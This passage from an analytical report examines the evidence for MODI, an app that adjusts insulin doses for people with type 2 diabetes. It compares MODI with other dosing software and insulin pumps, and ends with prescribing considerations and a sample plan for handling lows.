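The run-in accounts for part of the sensor's own effect, because participants had worn the sensor for at least two weeks before the researchers recorded their starting time in range. In FreeDM2, much of the improvement came soon after people put the sensor on, but some came too late for a run-in of two to four weeks to capture. Close Concerns' *FreeDM2 publication demonstrates A1c and TIR improvements with FreeStyle Libre 3* gives the sensor group's time in range as 40% at the start, 54% after 16 weeks and 60% after 32, though clinicians could add other drugs in the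 second half.

The run-in may not separate the sensor's effect on HbA1c from the app's. If the researchers in Ljubljana took the first blood test before people put the sensors on, the 0.38-point change includes the sensor's whole effect.

### No severe events in 45 people

DreaMed reports that the Ljubljana study had no serious adverse events related to the device, but 45 people are too few to show that such events are rare.

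If each person has a probability p of a severe event during the study, the chance that none of n people has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overstates the limit for the smallest groups.

| People with no severe event | True rate could still be as high as |
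|---|---|
| 16 (type 1 study) | 19% |
| 30 (type 2 participants in Ljubljana) | 10% |
| 45 (everyone in Ljubljana) | 7% |
| 102 (MODIUS, if it has none) | 3% |

These rates cover only the length of each study. A person who uses MODI for a year receives its advice for about five times as long as participants in the Ljubljana study did.

The true rates may be far lower than these limits. But if one user in 100 had a severe low within ten weeks because of the app's advice, there would still be a 64% chance that nobody in a study of 45 people had one, and a 36% chance in a study of 102. At the same rate, 1,000 out of 100,000 users would need someone's help.

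Severe lows are also uncommon in people who don't use dosing software. Over 32 weeks, FreeDM2 recorded two among the 105 people in the finger-prick group and none among the 198 with sensors. At the finger-prick group's rate, 45 people would have about a quarter of an event, on average, in ten weeks. Even if MODI made severe lows four times as common, a study the size of Ljubljana's would have roughly a one in three chance of recording none.

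The phrase "device-related" adds another uncertainty, because someone has to judge what caused each event. If a patient injects more insulin as the app recommends, skips dinner and collapses, one investigator may blame the dose and another the missed meal. A count of all episodes of severe low blood sugar, whatever their cause, would be easier to interpret.

Time below 54 mg/dL is a more practical measure for a small study, since most participants will spend at least a few minutes there, but it is still noisy. A person who spends 0.5% of the time below 54 accumulates about 100 minutes in two weeks, and two bad nights can account for all of it. A fall in the average is encouraging, but a few participants can still have more dangerous lows than before.

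### MODIUS

MODIUS takes place at three sites in the United States: a medical center in New York State and specialist diabetes clinics in Texas and Utah. The main measure is the change in time with glucose below 54 mg/dL from the two weeks of standard treatment to the four weeks before the week 12 visit. HbA1c is the secondary measure.

DreaMed registered the trial in May 2026 for people with type 1 diabetes only. Syfrah (2026) gives the original target as 36 people aged 18 to 75 and the end date as 1 January 2027. DreaMed later widened the trial to 102 people aged up to 80 with either type of diabetes, including people starting basal insulin. DreaMed may have begun with type 1 because it wants to extend MODI to people the current clearance leaves out.

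The Diary app in MODIUS includes DreaMed's bolus calculator, so participants in this trial have it alongside MODI. If their glucose after meals improves, it may be hard to tell how much each contributed.

The latest registry record, which the trial-listing site TrialX dates 27 June 2026, lists the trial as recruiting. Each participant needs 15 weeks to complete it, so the last one would have had to start by 18 September to finish by 1 January. The three sites would have needed to enroll about six people a week from the start to meet that date. DreaMed set the January date when it planned to enroll only 36 people, and the expanded trial may well take longer.

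The dates also make it unlikely that MODIUS played much part in the clearance. Clinical Trials Finder, a similar listing site, lists the start date as 25 May 2026, so the first participant couldn't have finished before 7 September, three weeks before DreaMed announced the clearance. The FDA may have seen early data but can't have had complete results. The Ljubljana study finished in time for the FDA to consider, but it isn't public whether DreaMed submitted it.

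MODIUS should give a better idea than the Ljubljana trial of whether MODI can raise doses safely, because it admits only people with an HbA1c above 7.5%, who are more likely to need higher doses. However, the same rule makes its HbA1c result more vulnerable to regression to the mean, a problem that mainly affected the subgroups in the Ljubljana trial. Since everyone in MODIUS has been selected for a high value, the average is likely to fall somewhat even if the app does nothing.

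An app that never raised a dose would probably do well on the main measure, time below 54 mg/dL, but it would be useless to most people with an HbA1c of 9%. The result will mean much more if time spent low stays the same while HbA1c falls and doses rise. Reporting the doses would also help separate the app's effect from the sensor's, since people in FreeDM2 improved without taking more insulin than the comparison group.

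MODIUS also can't show how MODI works in primary care practices that have no specialist, the setting for which DreaMed promotes it. The trial appears to take place mostly in specialist clinics, where an investigator decides whether each person is suitable for automatic insulin guidance. Patients who get the app from a busy family doctor may have less training and less help when something goes wrong.

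### Why the older randomized trial doesn't settle it

One substantial randomized trial, ADVICE4U (*Nature Medicine*, 2020), has tested DreaMed's software. It involved 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. For six months, half received dose changes from the software and half from physicians. Time in range was about 50% in the software group and 52% in the physician group, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for noninferiority.

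This was strong evidence that the software could help a clinic adjust pump settings about as well as its doctors did. But a clinician approved the software's advice before it reached the patient, so the trial didn't test what would happen if patients received every recommendation unchecked. If clinicians stopped even a few dangerous changes, the results were better than the software would have achieved alone.

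The patients and the treatment also differed. A pump delivers only rapid-acting insulin, and the software can set different rates for different hours of the day, whereas MODI adjusts a single basal injection that acts for a day or more. Adults with type 2 diabetes often need much larger doses and take other drugs that affect glucose.

In DreaMed's earlier study of software for people who inject insulin, participants in the second part received the advice directly, which is closer to how MODI works. But that study, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists with 48 participants, was also a single-arm trial.

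### A trial that could answer the question

A better test of MODI would give every participant the same sensor and the same number of contacts with the study team. Half would follow the app, and half would adjust their own dose using written instructions. Regression to the mean, the sensor and the extra attention would then affect both groups equally, and any remaining difference would be due to the method of choosing doses.

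Such a trial wouldn't have to be enormous. If the standard deviation of HbA1c changes between people is about one point, 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points. A pilot could be much smaller. For example, the University of Virginia's *New Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 30 people.

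Severe hypoglycemia is much harder to study. A trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, and that total is more than 20 times the number MODIUS plans to enroll. A reliable estimate for MODI will probably have to come from people who use the app after its launch, if someone systematically counts their severe lows.

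## Other dosing apps and insulin pumps

Before MODI, the FDA had cleared at least seven products that tell people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject. Most work like the paper sheet described earlier, with software applying a rule that a clinician chooses.

| Product | Insulin treatment | Glucose data | Who sets the first dose | Who approves changes | How often doses change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
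| MODI | Basal only or MDI | CGM | No clinician has to | Nobody | Not public; weekly in the Ljubljana study |
| d-Nav | Basal only, MDI or premixed | Mainly finger pricks | Clinician | Nobody | Up once a week at most, down daily |
| Dexcom Smart Basal | Basal only | CGM | Clinician | Nobody, below the clinician's maximum dose | Daily, for up to 90 days |
| UpDoc | Basal, mealtime or premixed | Finger pricks or CGM | Clinician | Nobody, within the clinician's plan | Depends on the plan |
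| Insulia | Basal | Finger pricks | Clinician | Nobody, within the clinician's plan | Depends on the plan |
| iSage Rx | Basal, alone or combined with a GLP-1 drug | Fasting finger pricks | Clinician | Nobody, within the clinician's plan | On days the plan specifies |
| BlueStar CGM calculator | Mealtime | CGM | Clinician, through the settings | Nobody approves single doses | New calculation for each meal |
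| Bigfoot Unity | MDI | CGM | Clinician | Clinician changes the settings | New calculation when the patient asks |

Unlike the others, BlueStar and Bigfoot Unity calculate single doses from settings that a clinician has chosen, as DreaMed's own bolus calculator does, so they don't replace titration. The BlueStar calculator, from the US company Welldoc, uses the meal's carbohydrate content, the latest sensor reading, how fast glucose is changing and the person's activity, according to Innolitics. AJMC's *FDA Clears Bigfoot BioMedical's Smart Insulin Pen Caps* describes Bigfoot Unity as an insulin pen cap that shows a recommended dose on its own small screen.

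iSage Rx is the closest to a paper sheet. The patient enters a fasting reading every morning, and on the days the clinician has chosen, the app applies the clinician's rule. The clinician can set the starting dose, the glucose target, the threshold for a low and the maximum dose. According to Innolitics' *iSage Rx (K242066)* (2024), the maker gave the FDA no data on glucose control, only a test of whether 15 patients and 17 clinicians could use the software. Insulia, from the French company Voluntis, does much the same for basal insulin.

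An older app from Eli Lilly was for people whose glucose stayed high despite a well-adjusted basal dose. The FDA cleared it in 2016 based on a randomized trial of the same dosing rule in written form. According to Innolitics (2016), the app raised a dose by no more than 1 unit a day and never recommended more than 30 units at once.

### Which ones are still sold

| Product | Latest sign that it is on the market |
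|---|---|
| d-Nav | Listed as in commercial distribution in July 2025 |
| Dexcom Smart Basal | Cleared in November 2025, with a launch planned soon afterwards |
| UpDoc | Cleared in December 2025 |
| iSage Rx | New version cleared in August 2024 |
| BlueStar | Two new versions cleared in August 2023 |
| Bigfoot Unity | Unclear since Abbott bought its maker in 2023 |
| Insulia | Unclear since the packaging company Aptar bought its maker in 2021 |

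Only d-Nav has a record of sale (AccessGUDID, *d-Nav*), and that record is more than a year old. *Dexcom Smart Basal wins FDA Clearance for Type 2 diabetes insulin support* (Shryock, 2025) reported that Dexcom said Smart Basal would join its 15-day G7 sensor shortly after the sensor's US launch. It is unclear whether clinics can prescribe Smart Basal yet. Clearance doesn't oblige a company to sell its product, so a doctor who prefers one of these products to MODI should first check that patients can get it.

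### d-Nav

d-Nav, from the Michigan company Hygieia, is the most important comparison because it has adjusted doses without a clinician's approval for years. It began as a handheld device with a built-in glucose meter, which the health service in Northern Ireland has used since 2013. The phone app came later, and the FDA cleared it on 4 February 2019.

A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting dose and one of four treatment plans. The patient then enters a glucose reading before every injection and gets a dose. Hygieia's summary of its FDA filing, reproduced in Innolitics' *d-Nav System* (2019), explains how the software revises those doses:

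- It compares a week of readings from the same time of day with a fixed target range, such as 80 to 130 mg/dL.
- The further the readings are from the target, the larger the change.
- It can raise a dose once a week at most, but it can lower one every day, after a single reading.
- A change can't exceed 20% of the dose, or 30% for increases in people on MDI. There is also a limit in units.
- It stops adjusting if the patient strays too far from the recommended doses, or if the total daily dose passes a threshold that the clinician has set.

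Under these rules, the invented patient from the earlier sections could go from 10 to 40 units in about eight weeks if her dose rose by the full 20% each week. If she then had low blood sugar overnight, the app could cut her next evening's dose by up to 8 units. MODI's limits on dose increases and on cuts after a low are not public.

Many of the Ljubljana participants on MDI often overrode MODI's advice. d-Nav might have stopped adjusting doses for some of them, depending on where Hygieia sets the limit in the last rule. That would have been safer than continuing to adjust doses for people who weren't injecting the recommended amount, but it would also have left them without new advice.

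A patient's own doctor doesn't have to approve d-Nav's dose changes, but according to the Digital Therapeutics Alliance's *DTx Product Profile*, Hygieia's care specialists monitor users' data and can help with medical problems. *d-Nav by Hygieia*, a page from ADCES, the US association of diabetes educators, describes a virtual clinic whose specialists educate patients and adjust doses. The published accounts of MODI don't mention a similar service.

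### Dexcom Smart Basal

Smart Basal's only function is to find a dose of basal insulin. It recalculates the dose every day until glucose is stable in the target range, and stops after 90 days at the latest. It works only with insulin glargine at the standard strength of 100 units per milliliter. If glucose goes low, it lowers the dose by an amount the clinician chose in advance.

The study that Dexcom submitted to the FDA had 14 participants, and five of them reached a final dose within 35 days. Another four were probably within five days of reaching theirs. Three reached the maximum dose allowed by the clinician or the software. Average time in range rose from 30.8% to 51.5%, and time below 70 mg/dL stayed at about 0.1% or less. Time in range rose most among three people who were new to insulin, from 16.8% to 65.7%.

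These are large gains, but the study had no comparison group, and people who start at 31% have a lot of room to improve. The study's formal test was also undemanding, because Dexcom only had to show that time in range was no worse after titration than before, according to the summary the FDA published with its clearance letter.

The errors in this study may be its most useful finding for MODI. Clinicians checked all 401 recommendations and changed 14 (3.5%). Thirteen changes followed a temporary fault that stopped data from reaching the system. The other came after a patient logged the same injection twice and the software recommended 0 units for the next dose. A clinician overrode it, according to Innolitics. A person using MODI would have to notice a mistake like that without help. Most people would probably question a dose of zero, but a recommendation of 26 units after a similar error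 might look normal.

Smart Basal's 90-day limit suits someone who is starting insulin and needs to reach the right dose quickly, but insulin needs keep changing afterwards. *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service* (Caffrey, 2019) gives an example from Hygieia's website of a man who injected 90 units a day when he started d-Nav, went up to 109 in two months and was down to 76 by month six. Companies pick such examples to impress, but the pattern is common. *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022), a briefing from NICE, which advises the English health service, describes a study of 246 long-term users in which 70% had periods when their total dose came down. One reason may be that lower glucose makes the body respond better to insulin. Someone who stays on 109 units when they need only 76 risks seriously low glucose. Software that keeps adjusting the dose therefore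 has a real advantage, and MODI has no announced time limit.

### UpDoc

UpDoc may be the closest product to MODI, though it is less well known than the others. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, nine months before DreaMed's announcement. It supports basal, mealtime and premixed insulin, and takes readings from a finger-prick meter or a CGM. Patients can report their glucose, meals and symptoms by talking or typing to a conversational program.

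The software calculates doses from the starting dose, maximum dose, glucose targets and adjustment rule that the clinician enters, and the conversational part doesn't make up doses. The FDA also agreed in advance to several kinds of future change, including carbohydrate counting and sliding scales, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic. That means the same data always lead to the same dose, which isn't true of a chatbot that writes its own answers.

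The FDA's summary lists no clinical studies of UpDoc. The company compared it with d-Nav, its predicate, and tested the software and its usability. Hygieia's summary for d-Nav describes no clinical trial either. The FDA regulates both products under an old regulation for lung-function calculators, which it also uses for software that calculates drug doses. DreaMed could have named d-Nav or UpDoc as MODI's predicate, since both advise patients directly and cover several injections a day. If it did, the FDA may have asked for less clinical evidence than it asked of Dexcom.

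### Whether MODI is the first

Companies in this market announce a first every year or two, and nearly all of these claims can be true at once if each is narrow enough. Hygieia called d-Nav the first phone app to titrate doses "for all types of insulin regimens" and send them directly to the patient. According to The Hospitalist, Welldoc said in 2023 that it was the first company with a cleared CGM-based mealtime calculator designed for adults on MDI, although Bigfoot Unity already gave people on MDI dose recommendations from CGM data. Dexcom (2025) described Smart Basal as the "first and only" CGM-integrated program for optimizing basal doses in type 2 diabetes.

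d-Nav's phone app sends insulin dose changes to the patient "without concurrence from the prescriber", according to Hygieia's 2019 summary, and NICE described it in 2022 as adjusting doses weekly without a professional's approval. The broadest of several claims that MODI was first is therefore wrong. It appears in the summary of Pennic's article, which calls MODI the first mobile app to deliver autonomous dose adjustments directly to people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin.

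DreaMed itself makes a narrower claim, that MODI is the first FDA-cleared product to use "glucose-monitoring data" to optimize doses automatically in type 2 diabetes for both basal-only treatment and MDI. Taken literally, this is also wrong, because d-Nav covers both treatments using finger-prick readings, which are a form of glucose monitoring. DreaMed presumably means continuous monitoring.

| Part of the claim | Earlier products | Is it new? |
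|---|---|---|
| Dose changes reach the patient without approval | d-Nav, Smart Basal, UpDoc | No |
| Covers both basal-only treatment and MDI | d-Nav, UpDoc | No |
| Uses CGM data | Smart Basal, BlueStar, Bigfoot Unity, UpDoc | No |
| Uses CGM data for both treatments | UpDoc, at least in part | Doubtful |
| Needs no setup by a clinician | None of the products compared here | Apparently yes |

UpDoc casts doubt on whether MODI is the first cleared product to combine CGM data with both treatments, but doesn't rule it out. The FDA's summary mentions a CGM only as one way of supplying glucose readings, and refers to the number of readings the software averages. UpDoc may therefore use a sensor just to replace finger pricks and ignore most of the glucose curve. Similarly, according to NICE, d-Nav accepts a reading from either a CGM or a meter. If MODI analyzes the whole curve to adjust both basal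 and mealtime doses, it may well be the first cleared product to do so.

Another program, Digital Routines, calculates and titrates both basal and mealtime doses, according to Innolitics. This is further evidence that programs covering both kinds of insulin aren't new.

MODI appears to be the first FDA-cleared app to adjust insulin from continuous glucose monitor data, for both basal-only treatment and multiple daily injections, without a clinician setting it up. According to FDA documents, d-Nav, Smart Basal, UpDoc and iSage Rx all need a clinician to enter a dose or a plan. The evidence that MODI needs no such step comes from press reports based on the company's account. Skipping this step isn't necessarily an advantage, because a clinician who sets a maximum dose protects the patient.

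### Randomized trials of similar software

MODI has no randomized trial of its own, but other programs that adjust insulin in type 2 diabetes do.

| Trial | Participants | Length | With the software | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav, 2019 | 181 outpatients | 6 months | HbA1c down 1.0 point | HbA1c down 0.3 points |
| University of Virginia, 2026 | 30 outpatients | 16 weeks | Time in range 54.1% to 75.3% | Time in range 50.2% to 55.3% |
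| Hospital trial, 2025 | 149 inpatients | 5 days | Time in range 76.4% | Time in range 73.6% |

The d-Nav trial, which Richard Bergenstal and colleagues published in *The Lancet*, is still the best evidence that software can safely adjust insulin at home without approval for each change. All participants had support from health professionals, and half also used d-Nav. HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points more in the d-Nav group. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 1.0 points, based on about 90 people in each group and the spread of results that NICE reports, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The two groups had low glucose about equally often.

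This is encouraging for MODI. An algorithm that relied on a few finger pricks a day did clearly better than professional support alone, and a CGM gives MODI far more information. But the trial is seven years old, and usual care may be harder to beat now that CGMs and GLP-1 drugs are much more common. The trial also tested the handheld device, and NICE found no evidence on whether the phone app works as well, though Hygieia says the software is the same.

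MODI differs much more from the device in the *Lancet* trial than d-Nav's own app does. A generic drug can rely on the original's trials because it contains the same molecule, but MODI shares no dosing formula with d-Nav, as far as anyone outside DreaMed knows. Given the same readings, two programs can recommend 22 and 28 units, and that difference may determine whether the patient has low blood sugar that night.

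Longer studies of d-Nav also suggest that some people might struggle with an app. In a British pilot, 28 of 122 people withdrew, 19 of them (16% of everyone who started) for reasons related to being unable to use the device correctly, even though it was made solely for guiding insulin doses. In the study of 246 long-term users, HbA1c fell from 9.4% to 7.1%, but the study included only people who had used d-Nav for more than 19 months, so the average leaves out those who gave up early, perhaps because it wasn't helping.

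The Virginia trial's method is closer to MODI's. Its algorithm used the previous two weeks of CGM data to recommend a new basal dose every week, according to the University of Virginia. The participants already injected basal insulin, and the researchers gave them all insulin degludec, a long-acting type. They assigned two people to the algorithm for each one who adjusted doses using finger pricks, the standard method, as Veeva's *The Effect and Safety of a Novel CGM Based Titration Algorithm* describes. That means about 20 people in the algorithm group and 10 in the other.

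Time in range rose by 21.2 percentage points with the algorithm and 5.1 without it, a difference of 16.1 points, or nearly four hours a day. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 28 points.

Part of the difference may also come from the sensor, since FreeDM2 showed that a CGM can raise time in range without any dosing software. If the Virginia participants who used the algorithm could also see their glucose all day, much of their advantage might have appeared without dose advice. Novo Nordisk, which makes degludec, paid for the Virginia trial.

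Still, the Virginia result makes it more plausible that MODI can help people who inject only basal insulin. It has little bearing on multiple daily injections (MDI), where software also has to identify which of four doses is wrong.

The hospital trial tested a program that its developers describe as artificial intelligence. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports that the program did no worse than senior endocrinologists, within a margin set in advance, and that adverse events didn't differ significantly. The comparison is demanding because most people with type 2 diabetes never see a senior endocrinologist.

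A hospital ward is also the easiest place for such software to do well, because staff can measure glucose at set times, record every injection and treat hypoglycemia within minutes, and meals arrive on a schedule. The program advised clinicians rather than patients at home. Five days is also very short for judging basal doses. The trial suggests that software can choose reasonable doses when its data are good, but the injection logs in Ljubljana appear to have been far less complete.

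*Once Weekly Insulin Icodec With Dosing Guide App* describes the largest trial with a dosing app, a 52-week randomized trial in 1,085 people who were new to insulin. One group injected icodec, the weekly insulin now sold as Awiqli, and followed an app. The other injected a daily basal insulin, and their clinicians adjusted the dose in the usual way. HbA1c fell by about 0.4 percentage points more with icodec and the app. Because the groups differed in both the insulin and the method of choosing the dose, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the app. A future trial of MODI would have the same flaw if it gave only the MODI group a sensor.

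### Pumps that adjust insulin by themselves

A person who wants less work than MODI requires can use automated insulin delivery, in which a pump replaces both basal and mealtime injections. The pump delivers small amounts of rapid-acting insulin all day through a thin tube under the skin. Most users still enter their meals so that the pump can give a larger dose.

These systems were for type 1 diabetes until August 2024, when the FDA extended Insulet's SmartAdjust software to adults with type 2, as AJMC's *FDA Expands Omnipod 5 AID System Label to Treat Type 2 Diabetes* (2024) reported. The software runs on the Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin. Tandem's Control-IQ+ and Medtronic's MiniMed 780G followed in 2025, and Sequel Med Tech's twiist in October 2026, bringing the number of systems cleared for type 2 to at least four.

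| System | Trial in type 2 diabetes | HbA1c | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | 305 adults, 13 weeks, single-arm | 8.2% to 7.4% | 45% to 66% |
| Control-IQ+ | 319 adults, 13 weeks, randomized | 8.2% to 7.3% (comparison group: 8.1% to 7.7%) | 48% to 64% (comparison group: 51% to 52%) |
| twiist | 307 adults, 13 weeks | Down 0.7 points | 57% to 73% |

The Omnipod figures come from the published trial. The FDA says it reviewed data from 289 people. For twiist, Bellini reports no comparison group, so regression to the mean and the extra attention participants get in a trial may explain some of the improvement, as they may for MODI.

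The Control-IQ+ trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, is the most informative of the three. Everyone wore a CGM, and the comparison group kept taking insulin as before, so the sensor can't explain the differences between the groups of 0.6 percentage points in HbA1c and about 14 percentage points in time in range. A trial of MODI with a similar design would settle the main question about the app.

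The pump trials also provide more evidence on safety. None of the 307 people in the twiist trial had severe hypoglycemia, so by the rule of three, the true rate over 13 weeks is unlikely to be above about 1%. The same limit for MODI, based on the Ljubljana study, is 7% over ten weeks. In the Control-IQ+ trial, one pump user had severe hypoglycemia.

Pumps may soon require less input from their users. Bellini describes a first trial of MiniMed Vivera, a newer Medtronic algorithm, in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. They spent 82.3% of the time in range when they announced every meal and 73.8% when they announced none, a difference of about two hours a day. Even the lower figure is above the usual goal of 70%. The participants already had well-controlled diabetes, and nobody knows yet whether the result holds for people with a higher HbA1c, let alone for people with type 2 diabetes. If it does,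 a pump could eventually take less daily attention than an app that depends on a log of meals and injections.

### What speaks for an app and what speaks for a pump

A pump can cut the flow of insulin while glucose is still falling, whereas MODI can only change the next dose. A pump also records exactly how much insulin it has delivered, so its calculations don't depend on the user remembering to log each dose.

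These advantages matter most to people on MDI, especially those whose meals and activity vary a lot or who have lows at night. They also matter to people who won't keep a log. For them, the evidence for a pump is now much stronger than the evidence for MODI.

But a pump is a lot of equipment for someone who needs one injection a day. The person has to wear it around the clock, change it every few days and learn what to do when it fails. A pump contains only rapid-acting insulin, so a blocked tube can leave the body with almost no injected insulin within hours, whereas a basal injection keeps working for a day or more. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin of their own, so a failure is less dangerous for them than for people with type 1, though it can still cause harm.

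Large doses are another practical problem. An Omnipod holds 200 units and lasts up to three days, so it suits someone who uses about 65 units a day. A person who needs 100 units a day would have to replace it every two days.

Pumps also require more work from clinics. Someone has to program the basal rates and insulin sensitivity settings that the twiist algorithm uses, and Bellini notes that some clinicians have little experience with pump therapy. MODI appeals most to practices like these. A family doctor who would never start a patient on a pump might prescribe an app, and a patient who dislikes the app can delete it and keep using the same pen. For many people, the choice may depend mainly on what their insurance covers.

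An app is a more proportionate choice than a pump for someone who takes only basal insulin and wakes up with high glucose every day, but Smart Basal, d-Nav and a paper dosing schedule are alternatives to MODI. Someone on multiple daily injections (MDI) who is willing to wear a pump currently has little reason to choose MODI first. MODI makes more sense for the many people on MDI who don't want a pump or can't get one.

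### Wearing a pump only to find the dose

In AID-BIT, the 16-person trial that Shakeri presented in Barcelona, some participants briefly wore an automated insulin pump, then went back to pen injections at the basal dose the pump had set.

The appeal of such a pump is that it can find the right dose quickly. Suppose the invented patient wore one and, once her glucose had settled, it delivered 37, 42 and 38 units of basal insulin on three consecutive days. The average is 39 units, one less than the 40 she needs. The paper rule would take 45 days to reach that dose.

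The conversion isn't exact, because a pump can deliver more insulin at 4 a.m. than at noon, while a basal injection acts at a fairly steady rate. The same daily total may therefore be too much at some hours. A cautious doctor might start this patient on 35 units and raise the dose from there. The clinic also needs a pump to lend for a few days and someone to teach the patient how to use it.

In AID-BIT, the comparison group, whose injections were adjusted from CGM data, did about as well as the pump group. With perhaps eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in time in range. If the result holds up, it supports using apps, which could provide the same kind of adjustment without a pump. It doesn't favor MODI over other apps, because the participants didn't follow MODI's dosing rule or schedule.

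## Prescribing the app and noticing when it goes wrong

A clinician who prescribes MODI no longer has to approve each dose change, but still has to decide whether the patient needs more insulin at all. MODI can only change insulin doses, so it can't recommend a different drug.

### Whether more insulin is the right treatment

For most people with type 2 diabetes, a GLP-1 drug should come before insulin. The systematic review *Early insulin initiation in type 2 diabetes* lists very high glucose, unexplained weight loss and ketosis as reasons to start insulin early. The last two suggest that the body is making too little insulin. *From guidelines to practice*, an Egyptian expert opinion for primary care, advises checking before starting insulin that the patient has taken adequate doses of other drugs for about three months.

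For someone already on insulin, the choice of treatment depends partly on when glucose is high. Suppose the invented patient from earlier sections takes 40 units of basal insulin and wakes at 120 mg/dL, but reaches 240 after dinner and has an HbA1c of 8.2%. Her basal dose is already right. A GLP-1 drug or mealtime insulin would treat the problem, while an app that adjusts only her basal insulin could make it worse.

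Starting a GLP-1 drug and MODI together is a poor idea, because the drug's dose usually rises in steps for months. Tirzepatide, for example, takes at least 20 weeks to reach its highest dose. MODIUS, DreaMed's current trial of MODI, requires four weeks on stable doses of other diabetes drugs. Under that rule, a patient working up to the highest tirzepatide dose would wait about 24 weeks to start MODI. A clinician can adjust the insulin by hand in the meantime.

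The clinician should also mention pumps. In ADA Meeting News' *GLP-1 RA use, technology, unique needs of individuals are recurring themes*, Alissa Segal, a pharmacy professor, says the American Diabetes Association now recommends offering automated insulin delivery to all adults who take insulin.

### Whether the patient fits

The app's Instructions for Use should say who can use it. MODIUS refers to these instructions, but no public copy had been found by early December 2026, so prescribers should ask DreaMed for one.

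The next best guide is the MODIUS trial's exclusion criteria, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. MODI's label may be looser or stricter. Some of the criteria only protect the trial's measurements, such as the exclusion of people with blood disorders that distort HbA1c. The registry doesn't explain the criteria, so the reasons below are the likely medical ones.

| MODIUS excludes people who | Likely reason |
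|---|---|
| Used premixed or NPH insulin in the past three months | Premixed insulin has fixed proportions, and NPH peaks some hours after the injection, which can cause lows overnight |
| Take more than 128 units of basal insulin a day, or more than 79 units in one mealtime injection | Percentage changes become very large: 20% of 128 units is about 26 units |
| Took steroid tablets or injections in the past two weeks, or plan to | Steroids raise glucose, so a dose that suits the course is too high once it ends |
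| Had more than one severe low in the past six months | They are at higher risk of another and may no longer feel the warning signs |
| Had ketoacidosis or a hyperosmolar crisis in the past six months | Too little insulin could quickly make them dangerously ill again |
| Are pregnant, breastfeeding or planning a pregnancy | Insulin needs change quickly in pregnancy, and glucose goals are stricter |
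| Have unstable or end-stage kidney disease | Insulin stays in the body longer, and the dose they need can shift |
| Have unstable heart disease, or had a heart attack, stent or bypass in the past year | A low releases adrenaline, which strains the heart and can disturb its rhythm |

Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that occurs when the body has too little insulin. A hyperosmolar crisis is extreme dehydration from very high blood glucose.

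The trial also excludes people over 80, people with eating disorders and people about to have major surgery. It admits people who have had one severe episode of low blood sugar in the past six months. A family doctor without a study team could reasonably be stricter and adjust such a patient's insulin by hand for a while.

DreaMed Diabetes' *endo.digital Platform HCP User Manual* (2023) shows why prescribers need to choose patients carefully. It covers DreaMed's earlier software for clinics, which doesn't account for age, weight, HbA1c, recent severe lows, illness, steroids or other diabetes drugs. DreaMed left those to the clinician who reviewed each recommendation. MODI may account for some of them, but prescribers should assume it doesn't until DreaMed says otherwise. The risk is greatest for older people and those with kidney disease or earlier lows.

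People on multiple daily injections (MDI) need an extra check. In MODIUS, their mealtime doses depend on the time of day or the size of the meal. Under the 2023 manual, clinicians are to write the doses for such plans themselves, although the manual also gives limits for changing them. DreaMed's older software may therefore have little track record with the mealtime plans in MODIUS.

MODIUS investigators must also be confident that each participant can operate the devices. In an ordinary clinic, the doctor could check this by asking the patient to log a dose, correct a wrong entry, and say what they would do if the app's recommendation jumped from 22 units to 44. A patient who would inject 44 units without questioning the change isn't ready for advice that no clinician checks.

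### The insulin and the sensor

Patients should bring their pens to the appointment, because their insulin may have changed since the last prescription. This matters more with weekly basal insulins, because their doses are much larger than daily ones. Novo Nordisk says that more than 70,000 US pharmacies carry its weekly insulin, Awiqli (Steinzor, 2026, *FDA Extends Once-Weekly Insulin to Youth With Type 2 Diabetes*). Someone who takes 40 units a day would need about 280 units of Awiqli a week. Eli Lilly's weekly insulin, Onswik, has fixed dose steps of up to 400 units a week (Campbell, 2026, *Weekly Insulin Efsitora Alfa (Onswik) Gains FDA approval for Type 2 Diabetes*).

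MODIUS requires one basal injection a day, so its results won't apply to people on either of the weekly insulins. Starting a weekly insulin while still following the app's daily plan with an old daily-insulin pen would be particularly dangerous, because it could double the dose.

Prescribers also need to check how MODI handles pens that combine basal insulin with a GLP-1 drug. DreaMed's older software accepts two of them, Xultophy and Soliqua. Every extra unit of insulin from these pens also adds some of the GLP-1 drug, and the maximum daily dose is 50 units for Xultophy and 60 for Soliqua. It isn't public whether MODI accepts these pens or applies those limits.

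The patient also needs a compatible CGM. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards recommend a CGM for adults on insulin, as Diabetes on the Net reports, though insurance may not cover it. MODIUS uses only Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3. A patient who is new to sensors should wear one for two weeks before starting MODI, as trial participants do. The clinic then has a baseline for judging the app and can see whether the basal dose is already too high.

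### A plan for lows

MODI can't act on a low while it is happening, so the clinician should check that the sensor's low alarm is on and loud enough to wake the patient. A written plan for the invented patient, based on standard advice for lows, could look like this:

- Below 70 mg/dL, take 15 grams of fast-acting sugar, such as half a cup of juice. Check again after 15 minutes and repeat if you are still low.
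- If you went below 54 or needed someone's help, call the clinic before your next injection.
- If you don't know why you went low, inject 10% less basal insulin than last time and log the dose you actually took. Then call the clinic.
- Never go above 45 units of basal insulin without calling, whatever the app recommends.
- Call before changing your dose if you are vomiting, can't eat, or have started steroids or a new diabetes drug.

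The patient should also have glucagon at home, and someone who lives with them should know how to use it. If the app recommends the old dose again after the patient has cut it, the clinic has to decide which dose is right.

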